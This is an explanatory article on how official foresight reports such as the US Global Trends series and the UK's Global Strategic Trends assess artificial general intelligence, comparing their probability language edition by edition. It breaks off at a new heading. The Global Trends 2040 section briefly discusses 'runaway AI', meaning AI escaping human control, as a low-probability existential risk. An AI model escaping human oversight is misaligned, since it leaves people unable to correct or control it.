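# How official national foresight reports assess artificial general intelligence

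## What foresight reports are and what counts as an estimate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Of the several kinds of government document that discuss it, foresight reports are the most public. They describe trends and possible futures, usually 5 to 30 years ahead, to help planners prepare. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and NATO publish such reports.

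Foresight reports mostly avoid making predictions. They can discuss AGI on page after page without committing anyone to a view of how likely it is, which makes it hard to find out what a government thinks about it. Intelligence agencies also produce intelligence estimates, in which analysts have to state likelihood in standard words. Readers of foresight reports need to know this difference so that they don't mistake a mention of AGI for a judgment about its likelihood.

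### Who writes the reports, and how

The best-known series is *Global Trends*, from the National Intelligence Council (NIC). The NIC is the long-term analysis body inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which heads the US intelligence community. It has published an edition about every four years since 1997, each looking about two decades ahead, and the seventh came out in March 2021. The council's Strategic Futures Group, whose abolition became public in August 2025, wrote it for policymakers drafting a national security strategy early in a new administration.

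For the 2021 edition, the Group began with four "structural forces" (demographics, environment, economics and technology), for which it thought the data allowed reasonably confident projections. It then considered how people, states and the international system might respond, which is less certain because it depends on human choices. Finally, it identified several key uncertainties and built five scenarios from them. Technology is therefore in the most confident part of the analysis. That placement suits AGI poorly, because nobody in 2021 had data on it comparable to demographers' counts of the people who will be 40 in 2040.

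Much of the work is talking to people. The Group consulted academics, civil society organisations in Africa, business leaders in Asia and high school students in Washington. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* credit the State Department's intelligence bureau with hosting dozens of workshops and exchanges with outside experts. They also credit contractors with organising simulations and scenario exercises.

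The British counterpart is Global Strategic Trends, which the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank, has produced since 2003. The seventh edition, *GST 7* (2024), looks out to 2055. For it, DCDC engaged more than 10,000 people and 47 academic institutions, produced over 60 research papers, and identified 22 trends under six "drivers of change". It used cross-impact analysis, in which analysts judge how strongly each trend affects the others, and tried out large language models, with staff checking the results. DCDC's account of the method doesn't break down the participants by field, so their number is weak evidence of expertise on AGI.

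The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* has a narrower subject, the effects of science and technology on the Alliance. It is written mainly for senior leaders.

All of these publishers attach caveats to their reports. The Strategic Futures Group wrote that *Global Trends* gives the National Intelligence Council's own perspective and is not "the official, coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community". It also called the series "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments". DCDC goes further and starts *GST 7* from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". In its summary of an earlier edition, *Global Strategic Trends Out to 2040*, the UK Ministry of Defence likewise stated that the report "does not predict the future". The NATO organisation offers "considered advice" and says that it does not represent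 the official position of NATO or its members.

The disclaimer in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* became stronger between the sixth and seventh editions. In the sixth, published in 2018, DCDC wrote that the findings were not government policy but did represent its own view. In the seventh, DCDC repeated that they were not government policy but no longer said they represented its view, even though the Chief of the Defence Staff and the ministry's top civil servant both signed a foreword commending the work.

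So a passage on AGI in one of these reports is not a government position, though it can influence one. Early findings from *GST 7* contributed to the UK's Integrated Review Refresh of 2023, a top-level statement of national strategy.

### Estimates and the words they use

The most formal American estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which the NIC also produces. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council* quotes a directive in which the Director of National Intelligence called the NIE the council's flagship product and the source of the community's "authoritative written judgments". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, officials circulate terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies then coordinate the text, which can take a long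 time. NIEs concentrate on foreign developments and do not directly compare US capabilities with those of other countries. This restriction is awkward for AGI because much of the leading research takes place in American companies.

In 2021 the NIC produced both kinds of document, each looking out to 2040. Seven months after *Global Trends 2040*, ODNI (2021) released the National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021), an NIE. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases climate change national intelligence estimate*, its findings were the consensus of all 18 members of the intelligence community. In the NIE, the analysts committed themselves to judgements that countries were collectively "unlikely" to meet the Paris climate goals and that India "almost certainly" would increase its emissions. They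 had only moderate confidence in their judgement of how fast energy systems would decarbonise, partly because technological breakthroughs are hard to predict.

A 20-year horizon and an unpredictable technology therefore do not, by themselves, stop the NIC from stating likelihoods. However, the climate analysts could use projections from federal science agencies and the UN's climate panel as a baseline, while AGI has no comparable body of agreed models.

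Intelligence estimators adopted standard terms for probability because people understood ordinary words differently. In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour. He told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* to argue for a fixed table of terms, but he persuaded few of the colleagues he called "poets", who thought such precision bogus.

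According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 NIE on Iraqi weapons led Congress to require, in 2004, that someone evaluate whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. A directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, followed in 2007. Its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood to choose from two sets of terms, each tied to percentages. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) includes the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

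| US range | US terms (either set) | UK range | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance / remote | above 0 to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely / highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely / improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds | about 40% to under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely / probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
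| 80–95% | very likely / highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain / nearly certain | about 95% to under 100% | almost certain |

The US and UK scales can attach different words to the same probability. An analyst who puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 40% has to write "unlikely" on the US scale and "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, and most readers would take those phrases quite differently. The UK government prefers words to bare figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. People also disagree about whether foresight reports should include probabilities in any form.

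Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks an event is. Analytic confidence is how sound the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are.

An analyst could thus call AGI before 2040 unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment, for instance because the evidence is a few conflicting surveys. ODNI bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. British analysts rate confidence separately as high, moderate or low.

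ODNI applies its standards to every analytic product "in a manner appropriate to its purpose", so on a plain reading "likely" in *Global Trends* should mean 55 to 80%. But *Global Trends* says in its foreword only that it relies on the fundamentals of ODNI's tradecraft, and it never mentions ODNI's table of probability terms, so a reader cannot be sure. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, which is a very different approach from opening a report by declaring prediction impossible.

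### Scenarios, "may" and "by 2040"

A scenario is an internally consistent story of one possible future. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* ends with five scenarios, including "A World Adrift" and "Competitive Coexistence". The Strategic Futures Group says it intends them to widen readers' sense of what could happen, not to predict the future.

The share of scenarios that include AGI is not an estimate of its probability. If AGI appears in one scenario out of five, its chance is not necessarily one in five, because the scenarios have no assigned probabilities and don't cover every possible future. Each scenario also combines AGI with other events. For example, suppose a scenario has AGI arriving, a single state controlling it and world trade collapsing. If each had an independent 70% chance, the whole scenario would have a chance of about 34%, about half that of AGI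 alone. An author can write a vivid AGI scenario while thinking AGI very improbable, to test whether a plan would survive it. An author who expects AGI can also leave it out to test the plan against something else.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), which the ministry offers "not as a definitive forecast", compares the five future worlds of *GST 7*. It calls a feature a "good bet" if it appeared in all the futures examined and a "probable bet" if it appeared in many. A third category holds unlikely developments that would have profound consequences. The report gives no percentages for any of the categories. "Probable" here describes how often a feature recurs across five invented worlds, which is useful to someone designing an army who wants equipment that works in most of them. But this recurrence is poor evidence of probability, because the inventors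 of all five worlds could have shared a wrong assumption about AI.

Like scenarios, verbs such as "may" and "might" can make it unclear whether a report is giving an estimate. Kent listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms of "possible", a word he wanted to reserve for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. He thought the word could properly be used to signal to readers that they should make contingency plans. American analysts similarly explained in a 2007 NIE on Iran that "might" or "may" can mark cases in which they are unable to assess the likelihood. Foreknowledge's *Analysts' judgement of probability* (2012), a newsletter article, reprints their note beside a UK Ministry of Defence scale on which "may" means anything from 10 to 60%. The same verb can therefore mean that there is no estimate or that there is a very loose one. The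 UK government now advises against wording such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because it implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

No outcome can prove "AGI could emerge by 2040" wrong, because "could" allows for AGI arriving by then or not. A deadline makes a statement testable only if the verb commits the author to a prediction. "AGI will emerge by 2040" is wrong if 2040 ends without AGI. "AGI is unlikely by 2040" commits an American analyst to a 20 to 45% chance. One outcome cannot refute that estimate, but a critic can collect many such judgements and check whether about the right share came true.

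The date also needs care because, in a report that looks ahead to 2040, "by 2040" may mean only "within the period under discussion". An author who thinks AGI is unlikely by 2040 has made no claim about the years after that.

### Names for AGI, and six levels of treatment

Older documents use other names for AGI, and the names are not exact synonyms.

- "Strong AI" began as a philosopher's term. John Searle used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Many later writers use it simply to mean AGI.
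- "Human-level AI" is the closest equivalent, although it leaves open which humans and which tasks.
- "Superintelligence" means AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. An author who dates it has in effect dated AGI too, to the same time or earlier.
- The "singularity" is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or follow what comes next. It normally presupposes AGI, but it is very hard to check, because nobody has agreed what would show that it had happened.

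A statement that mentions only "AI" does not count as a statement about AGI. For example, one of DCDC's trends in *GST 7* is that societies and economies "will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". That is a firm statement about AI, but it could come true even if no one ever builds AGI.

This section sorts documents into six levels by how close they come to giving an estimate. The examples below are invented.

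| Level | Treatment of AGI | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | "AI will take over much routine office work by 2040." |
| 2 | Mentioned | "Some researchers believe that AGI could emerge." |
| 3 | Defined | "AGI, meaning a system that can do most mental work as well as people can, may emerge." |
| 4 | Developed in a scenario | "It is 2038, and the first AGI has been running the port of Rotterdam for a year." |
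| 5 | Ranked in likelihood words | "AGI is unlikely before 2040." |
| 6 | Given a number or date | "We see a 30% chance of AGI before 2040." |

Only levels 5 and 6 contain an explicit estimate, meaning a statement that someone can later check. But if a report gives a percentage (level 6) without defining AGI, nobody can settle whether the event occurred. An estimate of "unlikely" is easier to check than such a percentage if it comes with a clear definition of AGI and a published table of terms.

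Forecasts quoted from other sources are harder to classify. If an author cites a survey of researchers that gives 2060 as the median date for AGI, that estimate is the researchers', unless the author also adopts it.

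## US Global Trends reports from 1997 to 2017

The National Intelligence Council's first *Global Trends* report, published in 1997, does not mention AI. The sixth, published in 2017, warns of existential risks from AI but touches on AGI in only half a sentence, to point out that AI "less capable than human intellect" would be dangerous too.

ODNI lists seven editions. The table covers the first six and assigns a level to each one's treatment of AGI where there is enough evidence to do so. Level 1 means AGI is absent from the report, and level 2 means the report mentions AGI without defining it.

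| Edition | Looks ahead to | Treatment of AI | Level for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2010* (1997) | 2010 | None | 1 |
| *Global Trends 2015* (2000) | 2015 | None in the science and technology chapter | 1 for the main chapters |
| *Mapping the Global Future* (2004) | 2020 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| *Global Trends 2025* (2008) | 2025 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| *Global Trends 2030* (2012) | 2030 | Robotics, as a manufacturing technology | Unsettled |
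| *Paradox of Progress* (2017) | About 2035 | Threat to jobs, danger if unregulated, existential risk | 2 |

"Unsettled" does not mean that a report leaves the subject out. A mention in the preface or summary is enough to show that a long report covers a subject, but the report may also cover subjects that neither one mentions.

### 1997: the most likely course and no surprises

The first edition grew out of conferences that the council and the Institute for National Strategic Studies held at National Defense University in autumn 1996 with academics, journalists, business people and officials. The council gave the report a limited release in February 1997 and published a revised version for the general public that November. The revised version is still available on ODNI's *IC Technical Specifications* web page.

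Global Trends 2010 names six trends: population, income per head, food, communications, energy and military technology. It doesn't mention AI, robots or machines with human-level ability under any name, which puts this edition at level 1. It discusses computing as a communications revolution that makes information cheap to move, and as part of the technology behind precision weapons. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, between the report's two releases, but the November version doesn't mention the match. The omission is forgivable, since a machine that could only play chess was poor evidence that AGI was near.

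The omission of AGI is weak evidence of what the council thought about it, because the council's method would have excluded it anyway. *Global Trends 2010* aimed to present the most likely consequences of existing trends, not to "forecast" surprises, and it treated sharp breaks with the past as rare. In 1997, AGI by 2010 would have been an extremely sharp break. Analysts would therefore have left it out whether they gave it a 2% chance or had never heard of the idea.

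The idea of greater-than-human intelligence predates the Global Trends reports. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The council made flat predictions with deadlines on other subjects. It said Saddam Hussein would be gone from Iraq by 2010, and he was. It expected the world population to pass 7 billion by the same year, which happened in 2011. It also said that within 15 years North Korea would be transformed and military tension on the peninsula eliminated, which was badly wrong. A general reluctance to predict can't explain why AI is missing from this edition. Either nobody raised it, or nobody thought it a likely development of the next 13 years.

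### 2000: a technology chapter without AI

The National Intelligence Council tried to correct its earlier neglect of technology in the next edition, *Global Trends 2015* (2000). It made science and technology one of seven "drivers" of the future and promised to examine them more carefully. The chapter on them covers information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology, but not AI or robotics. The nearest things to thinking machines are neural prosthetics, such as retinal implants, and materials that sense and respond to their surroundings. The report mentions unmanned aircraft elsewhere, but only as one way to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

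The edition is at level 1 based on these chapters. This rating doesn't cover the appendix, which contains four alternative futures and is a more natural place to discuss a speculative technology.

The council had asked technologists for help. It co-sponsored conferences on the information revolution at RAND, a symposium on future threat technologies at MITRE, and a dialogue between soldiers and scientists on "far future warfare". These events may not have included anyone who worked on AI. The field's reputation had sunk after the commercial hopes of the 1980s failed, and many researchers avoided calling their work AI.

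In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in a prominent *Wired* article that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could endanger the human species. He expected intelligent robots by about 2030. The council's technology chapter, published eight months later, covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology but left out robotics. The omission is defensible because the chapter's horizon was 2015, and even Joy didn't expect such robots by then.

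The council also acknowledged that it could foresee little in this area. It had fairly high confidence in its projections of population and natural resources, which mainly extended known trends. It projected a population of 7.2 billion for 2015, and the actual figure was only slightly higher. It described its judgements on technology as distilled expert opinion and as more speculative, because they depended on choices that societies had yet to make. It listed science and technology among eight subjects "too tough to call with any confidence or precision", and recalled that few people in 1985 had predicted the effects of the information revolution.

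Treating technology as hard to foresee suits AGI better than its place among the more predictable forces in the 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*.

*Global Trends 2015* gives likelihoods for some of its forecasts. The council saw "a better-than-even chance" that military confrontations would break out in East Asia over the next 15 years. It called the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, unlikely to come into force soon or without substantial changes. The treaty came into force in February 2005, about four years after the report. The National Foreign Intelligence Board, the committee of agency heads that also approved National Intelligence Estimates, cleared the report for publication, although the Director of Central Intelligence introduced it as "not a traditional intelligence assessment".

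The series could therefore include statements of probability from early on, and senior intelligence officials were willing to publish them. The council could have written in 2000 that machines with human-level ability were very unlikely by 2015. That would have been correct, and it would have given later authors a baseline to revise.

The council did revise its other judgements in this way. *Global Trends 2015* reviews the 1997 edition and concedes that it failed to foresee the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. This understates the failure. Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, but when the council reissued the report that November, it still expected sustained growth across East Asia and said that the year's events had supported its analysis.

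The error was embarrassing, but the council could recognise it because the original claim was definite. The council had written nothing about AGI that it could later judge right or wrong.

### 2004 to 2012: more possibilities, fewer predictions

The 2004 edition, *Mapping the Global Future*, looked ahead to 2020, but there is little evidence of how it treated AI. The evidence on the 2008 edition, *Global Trends 2025*, is better, though it concerns the method more than the content. The chairman of the National Intelligence Council introduced that report as "not meant to be an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". It was meant to offer a range of possibilities and potential discontinuities, so that readers would notice developments they might otherwise miss.

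Global Trends 2010, the first edition, published in 1997, looked for the most likely course of events and set discontinuities aside as rare. Global Trends 2025, published in 2008, nearly reversed this approach by looking for discontinuities and no longer claiming to predict. The change made room for AGI, which the 1997 approach could leave out as too improbable, but it also let a report include AGI without saying how improbable it was.

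In the 2008 edition, the National Intelligence Council wrote that each edition had drawn on larger and more diverse groups of experts, and that the first had relied mainly on expertise inside the intelligence community. That year the council also issued a separate conference report, *Disruptive Civil Technologies*, which appears in ODNI's publications list. It is unclear from the title alone whether the report discussed AI.

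For the 2012 edition, *Global Trends 2030*, there is a detailed summary by a reader. Cannon (2014), in *Reflections on Global Trends 2030*, reports that the council sorted the key technologies into four groups:

- information technology, including big data, social media, cybersecurity and surveillance
- manufacturing and automation, with 3D printing and robotics as the examples
- technologies for securing food, water and energy
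- health technologies, meant both to relieve disease and to improve well-being

Robots thus first appear in the series as factory equipment, grouped with 3D printers. Human augmentation, the use of technology to give healthy people greater abilities, would belong in the health group, though "improving well-being" could cover much milder things. Cannon also suggests that better AI and robotics might make up for worker shortages in ageing countries, but he seems to be giving his own opinion, so the remark is not reliable evidence of the council's view.

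According to Cannon's quotations, the council was confident that technological change would accelerate, and it worried that individuals and small groups would gain the power to commit violence on a scale once reserved for states, through precision strikes, cyber tools and bioterrorism. Its four scenarios for 2030 depended on economic decline and conflict, cooperation between the United States and China, inequality, and the rise of actors other than states. As Cannon describes them, none depends on advances in AI.

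Cannon doesn't mention human-level machine intelligence in his essay on the 2012 edition, which suggests that AGI was not a main theme of the report. He had good reason to mention any passage on the subject, because he is a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to overcome human limits, and he wrote the essay to draw attention to what the report said about technology. But the essay is short and the report is long, so he could easily have left out a sentence or a box about AGI.

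The 2012 edition came out in December. That autumn, a neural network running on graphics processors had won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the modern boom in AI. The council could hardly have recognized the importance of that result within weeks, while finishing the report. The next edition, four years later, was the first it could write with knowledge of the boom.

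### 2017: dangerous with or without AGI

*Paradox of Progress* appeared in January 2017, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Many experts had expected computers to need another decade to play Go that well. The council's staff spent two years on the report, visiting more than 35 countries and gathering ideas from over 2,500 people. They deliberately left a year out of the title, which matters for the argument about probabilities, but ODNI now lists the report as "Global Trends 2035".

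Official descriptions of the report's standing don't quite agree. ODNI's short announcement, *NIC Releases Global Trends* (2017), calls it the "Intelligence Community's major assessment" of the next two decades. But in the report itself, the council's chairman, Gregory Treverton, wrote that it was not the community's coordinated view, a disclaimer that also appears in the 2021 edition.

Among the editions whose treatment of AI is known, *Paradox of Progress* (2017) is the first to mention AI in its summary pages. In its overview of key trends, the National Intelligence Council wrote that automation and AI "threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust", and that they might displace workers and close off the usual route by which poor countries develop. On that route, a poor country attracts factories because its wages are low, then moves on to better-paid work. If robots can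 run the factories, low wages are less of an attraction, and the country may never get the factories it needs to start developing.

The overview also mentions robotic systems among the weapons with which attackers could hit infrastructure from a distance.

Technology plays a part in all three of the council's scenarios, but judging by the council's summaries, none of them depends on AGI. In "Islands", growth is slow, countries turn inward, and new technologies transform work and trade. In "Orbits", disruptive technologies help raise the risk of war between major powers, and someone uses a nuclear weapon. In "Communities", information technology lets local governments and private groups take over work from national governments.

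The strongest language is in the main text, where the council wrote that the existential risks from some applications of new technology "are real, especially in synthetic biology, genome editing, and AI". An existential risk is usually understood as a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole long-term future.

However, the sentence gives little indication of how likely a catastrophe is, because "real" only rules out a probability of zero. Someone could agree with it whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in ten thousand or one in three. The council also did not specify which applications of AI it meant, or whether the catastrophe would require a machine as capable as a person.

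The second warning is more specific. The National Intelligence Council wrote that AI developed without regulation is "likely to be inherently dangerous", "even if less capable than human intellect". The second phrase is the closest the 2017 edition comes to discussing AGI. It shows that the Council had human-level AI in mind, but the warning covers weak and strong AI alike, so accepting it doesn't commit a reader to any view on when, or whether, AGI will arrive.

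The word "likely" has a set range in ODNI's table, but here it applies to the danger, so the sentence gives no explicit estimate of whether AGI will arrive. The judgement about danger would also be hard to score, because "inherently dangerous" describes a property rather than an event, and nobody can say what would have to happen, or by when, for the council to be wrong. The condition about regulation adds to the difficulty, because governments could regulate AI a little and leave it unclear whether the condition still applied.

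This puts the edition at level 2. It mentions AI that matches human intellect but doesn't specify whose intellect or at which tasks, and it gives no probability or date for the arrival of such AI.

There are good reasons to warn about AI without relying on a forecast of AGI. An official who accepts the council's warning has a reason to set safety rules at once, without having to resolve experts' wide disagreement about AGI. Forecasts of AGI had a poor record by 2017, so a warning that depended on one would have been easy to dismiss. Systems well short of human ability can also do serious harm, for example by steering a weapon to the wrong target or shutting down part of a power grid.

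This approach lumps together dangers of very different sizes. A faulty system that an operator can switch off requires testing and liability rules. A system that can outthink its operators may require measures that take decades to agree, such as treaties, so it matters a great deal when such a system might arrive. The 2017 edition mentions both kinds of danger but gives planners no help in deciding how much of a budget to spend on the second.

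### Lost jobs in the main text and the annex

The 2017 edition seems to contradict itself on employment. In the main text, the National Intelligence Council warned that automation and AI threaten "vast swaths of current jobs", but in the annex's chapter on technology, it wrote that fears of widespread displacement "have proven unfounded".

The two statements don't contradict each other, because the annex remark is about what has happened so far and the warning is about what may come. But a reader who looks up only one of them will get the wrong impression of the council's view. The warning has no number or date, so "vast swaths" could mean a tenth of all jobs or half of them. A threat to current jobs also doesn't have to mean mass unemployment, since people may find other work.

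Whether the past is a good guide here depends on why the earlier fears proved wrong. When machines took over farm work and then factory work, goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and new jobs appeared in making and selling those things. Displaced workers, or more often their children, took those jobs. The process was often slow and painful, and it depended on there being tasks that machines couldn't do.

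AI short of human ability leaves many of those tasks to people, so the historical record in the annex is a fair starting point for judging its effects. But AGI could by definition do most cognitive jobs, both old and new, so displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move into. Some economists reply that people would still find work, because even very capable machines would be scarce and their owners would use them where they were most valuable. That is a reason to expect that jobs would remain, but not that they would pay enough to live on.

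The annex's reassurance therefore holds only if AI stays well below human level, and the main text's warning becomes much more serious if it doesn't. The council had not indicated how likely AGI was by about 2035, and a reader in 2017 needed some idea of this to choose between the two.

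## Global Trends 2040 and its chart of machine intelligence

The seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040* (March 2021), defines AGI and includes it in a chart, but does not estimate how likely AGI is or when it might arrive. That puts it at level 3, one step above the 2017 edition, which mentioned human-level AI only in passing. The National Intelligence Council did group "runaway AI" with nuclear war and other "low-probability" events. The report does estimate other things, giving likelihoods or figures for cybersecurity, biotechnology and satellite servicing.

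The passages on AGI in *Global Trends 2040*, published on 8 April 2021, are on page 58 and easy to miss. The technology entry in the National Intelligence Council's one-page overview mentions neither AI nor AGI. In the opening pages of the full report, the council treats AI mainly as a source of growth. Countries that use it to raise productivity could deliver more services, reduce their debts and pay some of the costs of ageing populations. The Council on Foreign Relations' short notice of the report, *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* (2021), highlights demographic shifts, economic turbulence, climate change and technological innovation, but not AI.

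### Three wordings of one definition

The AGI passages are in the National Intelligence Council's *Technology*, a 12-page chapter that also covers biotechnology, new materials and networked devices. Three different descriptions of AGI appear on the same page:

- In the main text, AGI is a possible future system that "may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity".
- In the chart's caption, the words "or exceed" are missing.
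- A label inside the chart reads "match or exceed human capability and intelligence".

The missing words matter because a machine that only matches people adds to the supply of skilled labour, while one that exceeds them might devise weapons or strategies that no human expert would find. The omission is probably an editing slip, since the caption otherwise repeats the main text almost word for word. But anyone who quotes only the caption will understate what the council meant by AGI.

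The label also uses "capability" where the main text uses "understanding and learning capacity". These differ because a machine could learn as well as a person but be useless at most jobs until somebody trained it, or do most jobs well without it being clear that it understood anything. Capability is much easier to test. None of the three wordings specifies which human being or which tasks, so even a dated forecast would have been hard to check.

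The main text includes the word "may" in its definition of AGI. Taken literally, this would make AGI any system that might one day match a person, which could cover a lot of software. The council presumably meant that AGI is a system that matches or exceeds a person, and that such a system may exist in the future. On that reading, it combined a definition with a very weak forecast, dated only "in the future". It did give a date for the benefits of AI in general, predicting in the next sentence that by 2040 AI applications "will benefit almost every aspect of life".

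### The chart

The chart, "Trajectory of Artificial Intelligence", plots "machine intelligence" against the years 1970 to 2060. Narrow AI, which performs "one specific task", is in the lower region. The examples are airplane autopilot, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. AGI is above narrow AI, and a note reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

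The start of the chart's AGI region is not a forecast date. The vertical axis has no units, so the chart has no measured curve that crosses the human level in a particular year. In the note, the council also disclaimed any date that a reader might infer from the drawing.

The chart's axis runs to 2060, 20 years past the report's horizon, which let the council show AGI without claiming that it would exist by 2040. The end of the axis is therefore also a poor guide, and readers can't infer from it that the council expected AGI by 2060.

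The word "unclear" is honest but gives planners very little information, since it could describe a 5% or a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. It also doesn't specify whether the doubt is about AGI arriving at all or only about the timing. The council could have given a likelihood and added that it had low confidence in it.

A bigger problem is that the chart has only two categories, and GPT-3 fits neither. The AI company OpenAI released this language model in June 2020, nine months before the date on the report. It could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task, so it was plainly not a system for "one specific task", but it was well below human level at most of these tasks.

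A planner would watch partly general systems like GPT-3 for signs that AGI was getting closer. If the only categories are narrow AI and AGI, the planner has no intermediate stage to look for, and AGI seems to arrive all at once.

Antilock brakes, at the bottom of the chart, also fit poorly with the caption's definition of AI as "cognition and creative problem solving" by machines. They release pressure when a sensor detects that a wheel is about to lock, which is hardly creative.

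### "Runaway AI" as a low-probability event

In the last paragraph of the technology chapter, the National Intelligence Council wrote that technological advances may increase the number of existential threats, which it described as threats that "could damage life on a global scale". This definition is broader than the usual one and would arguably include COVID-19.

The council then listed some "anthropomorphic risks": runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. "Anthropomorphic" means human-shaped, so the council must have meant "anthropogenic", or caused by humans. It called these risks "low-probability, high-impact events" and added that they are difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for.

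In 2017 the council had written only that the existential risks from some uses of AI were real, which rules out only a probability of zero. "Low-probability" is somewhat more specific because it also rules out a high probability. It still commits the council to little, because the phrase isn't one of ODNI's standard terms and so has no percentage range, and the council didn't say what period it covered.

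A risk that is low in any one year can be high over several decades. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 18% over 20 years and about 55% over 80 years. It also matters whether the phrase describes each risk or all four together. If each had an independent 5% chance over some period, the chance of at least one would be about 19%.

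Readers can't infer the council's view of AGI from its view of runaway AI either. The council didn't define runaway AI, but the phrase usually means AI that has escaped human control. If only an AGI could escape, the probability of runaway AI is the probability of AGI multiplied by the probability that people would then lose control of it. For example, a 2% chance of runaway AI could come from an 80% chance of AGI and a 2.5% chance of losing control, or from a 4% chance of AGI and a 50% chance of losing control.

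The first forecaster would advise a government to expect AGI and plan for its effects on jobs and military power, while the second would say that AGI probably isn't coming but would have about an even chance of running out of control if it were built. Both could agree with every word of the council's paragraph. Readers can learn even less about AGI from the paragraph if AI well short of AGI could also run out of control, a possibility that the 2017 edition's warning about less capable systems leaves open.

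The council probably didn't mean "low-probability" as a considered judgement about AI. "Low-probability, high-impact" is a stock phrase in risk planning, and the chapter offers no evidence for applying it here. Analysts who call nuclear war unlikely can at least point to the decades since 1945 without one. The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2021 was much weaker evidence, because nobody had yet built a system that could plausibly cause one by escaping control.

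### What the council was willing to estimate

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the National Intelligence Council made much more definite claims. The table compares some of its statements and gives the percentage ranges that ODNI's standards attach to the same words. The council never says it used those ranges, so they are only a plausible reading.

| Subject | Wording | ODNI range | Date in the statement |
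|---|---|---|---|
| Greater connectivity making people and institutions more vulnerable to cyberattack | "almost certainly" | 95–99% | None |
| Governments routinely servicing satellites in orbit | "probably" | 55–80% | 2040 |
| Techniques for confusing an enemy's AI | "likely to emerge" | 55–80% | None |
| Biotechnology reducing disease, hunger and dependence on petrochemicals | "most likely" | Not a standard term | 2040 |
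| Share of the world economy that biotechnology affects | "potentially" 20 percent | Not a standard term | 2040 |
| Runaway AI and three other catastrophes | "low-probability" | Not a standard term | None |
| AGI | "may match or exceed" human capacity | None | "In the future" |

The 20 percent figure in the table is the share of global economic activity that biotechnology could affect by 2040, not a probability. The word "potentially" leaves open how likely that effect is.

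The council did explain that the figure came from projecting the growth of the "bioeconomy", the part of the economy based on biotechnology, relative to GDP. The starting point was uncertain. The United States put its own bioeconomy at about 5.1% of its economy in 2019, while European Union and UN estimates with a broader definition went as high as 10% for Europe. To reach 20% by 2040, the world share would have to grow by about 6.7% a year if it started at 5.1%, but only about 3.4% a year if it started at 10%.

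The council published the biotechnology forecast even though it depends heavily on what counts as biotechnology. The difficulty of defining AGI therefore can't be the whole reason for leaving out an AGI estimate.

A better reason for treating AGI differently is that it would have no precedent. Biotechnology already had sales that analysts could add up and project forward, and satellite servicing had begun by 2020, when a commercial spacecraft docked with an ageing satellite to keep it working. The council also warned at the start of the chapter that technological timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a major application can be hard to see.

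This justifies a wide range or low confidence but is a weaker argument for giving no estimate. In 2021 there were already surveys of when AI researchers expected human-level machines, and the council could have reported how widely the answers varied without endorsing any of them.

The council was much more definite about AI in general. It wrote that AI "will transform almost all industries" and will give strong advantages to countries that build it into their military systems. By March 2026 AI was a major subtheme of the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, which noted its use in combat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). This fits the council's forecast about warfare but doesn't test the statement that AGI's emergence was unclear. The missing estimate matters more now that some researchers think AGI could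 plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, which is within the report's horizon.

### An indirect estimate about jobs

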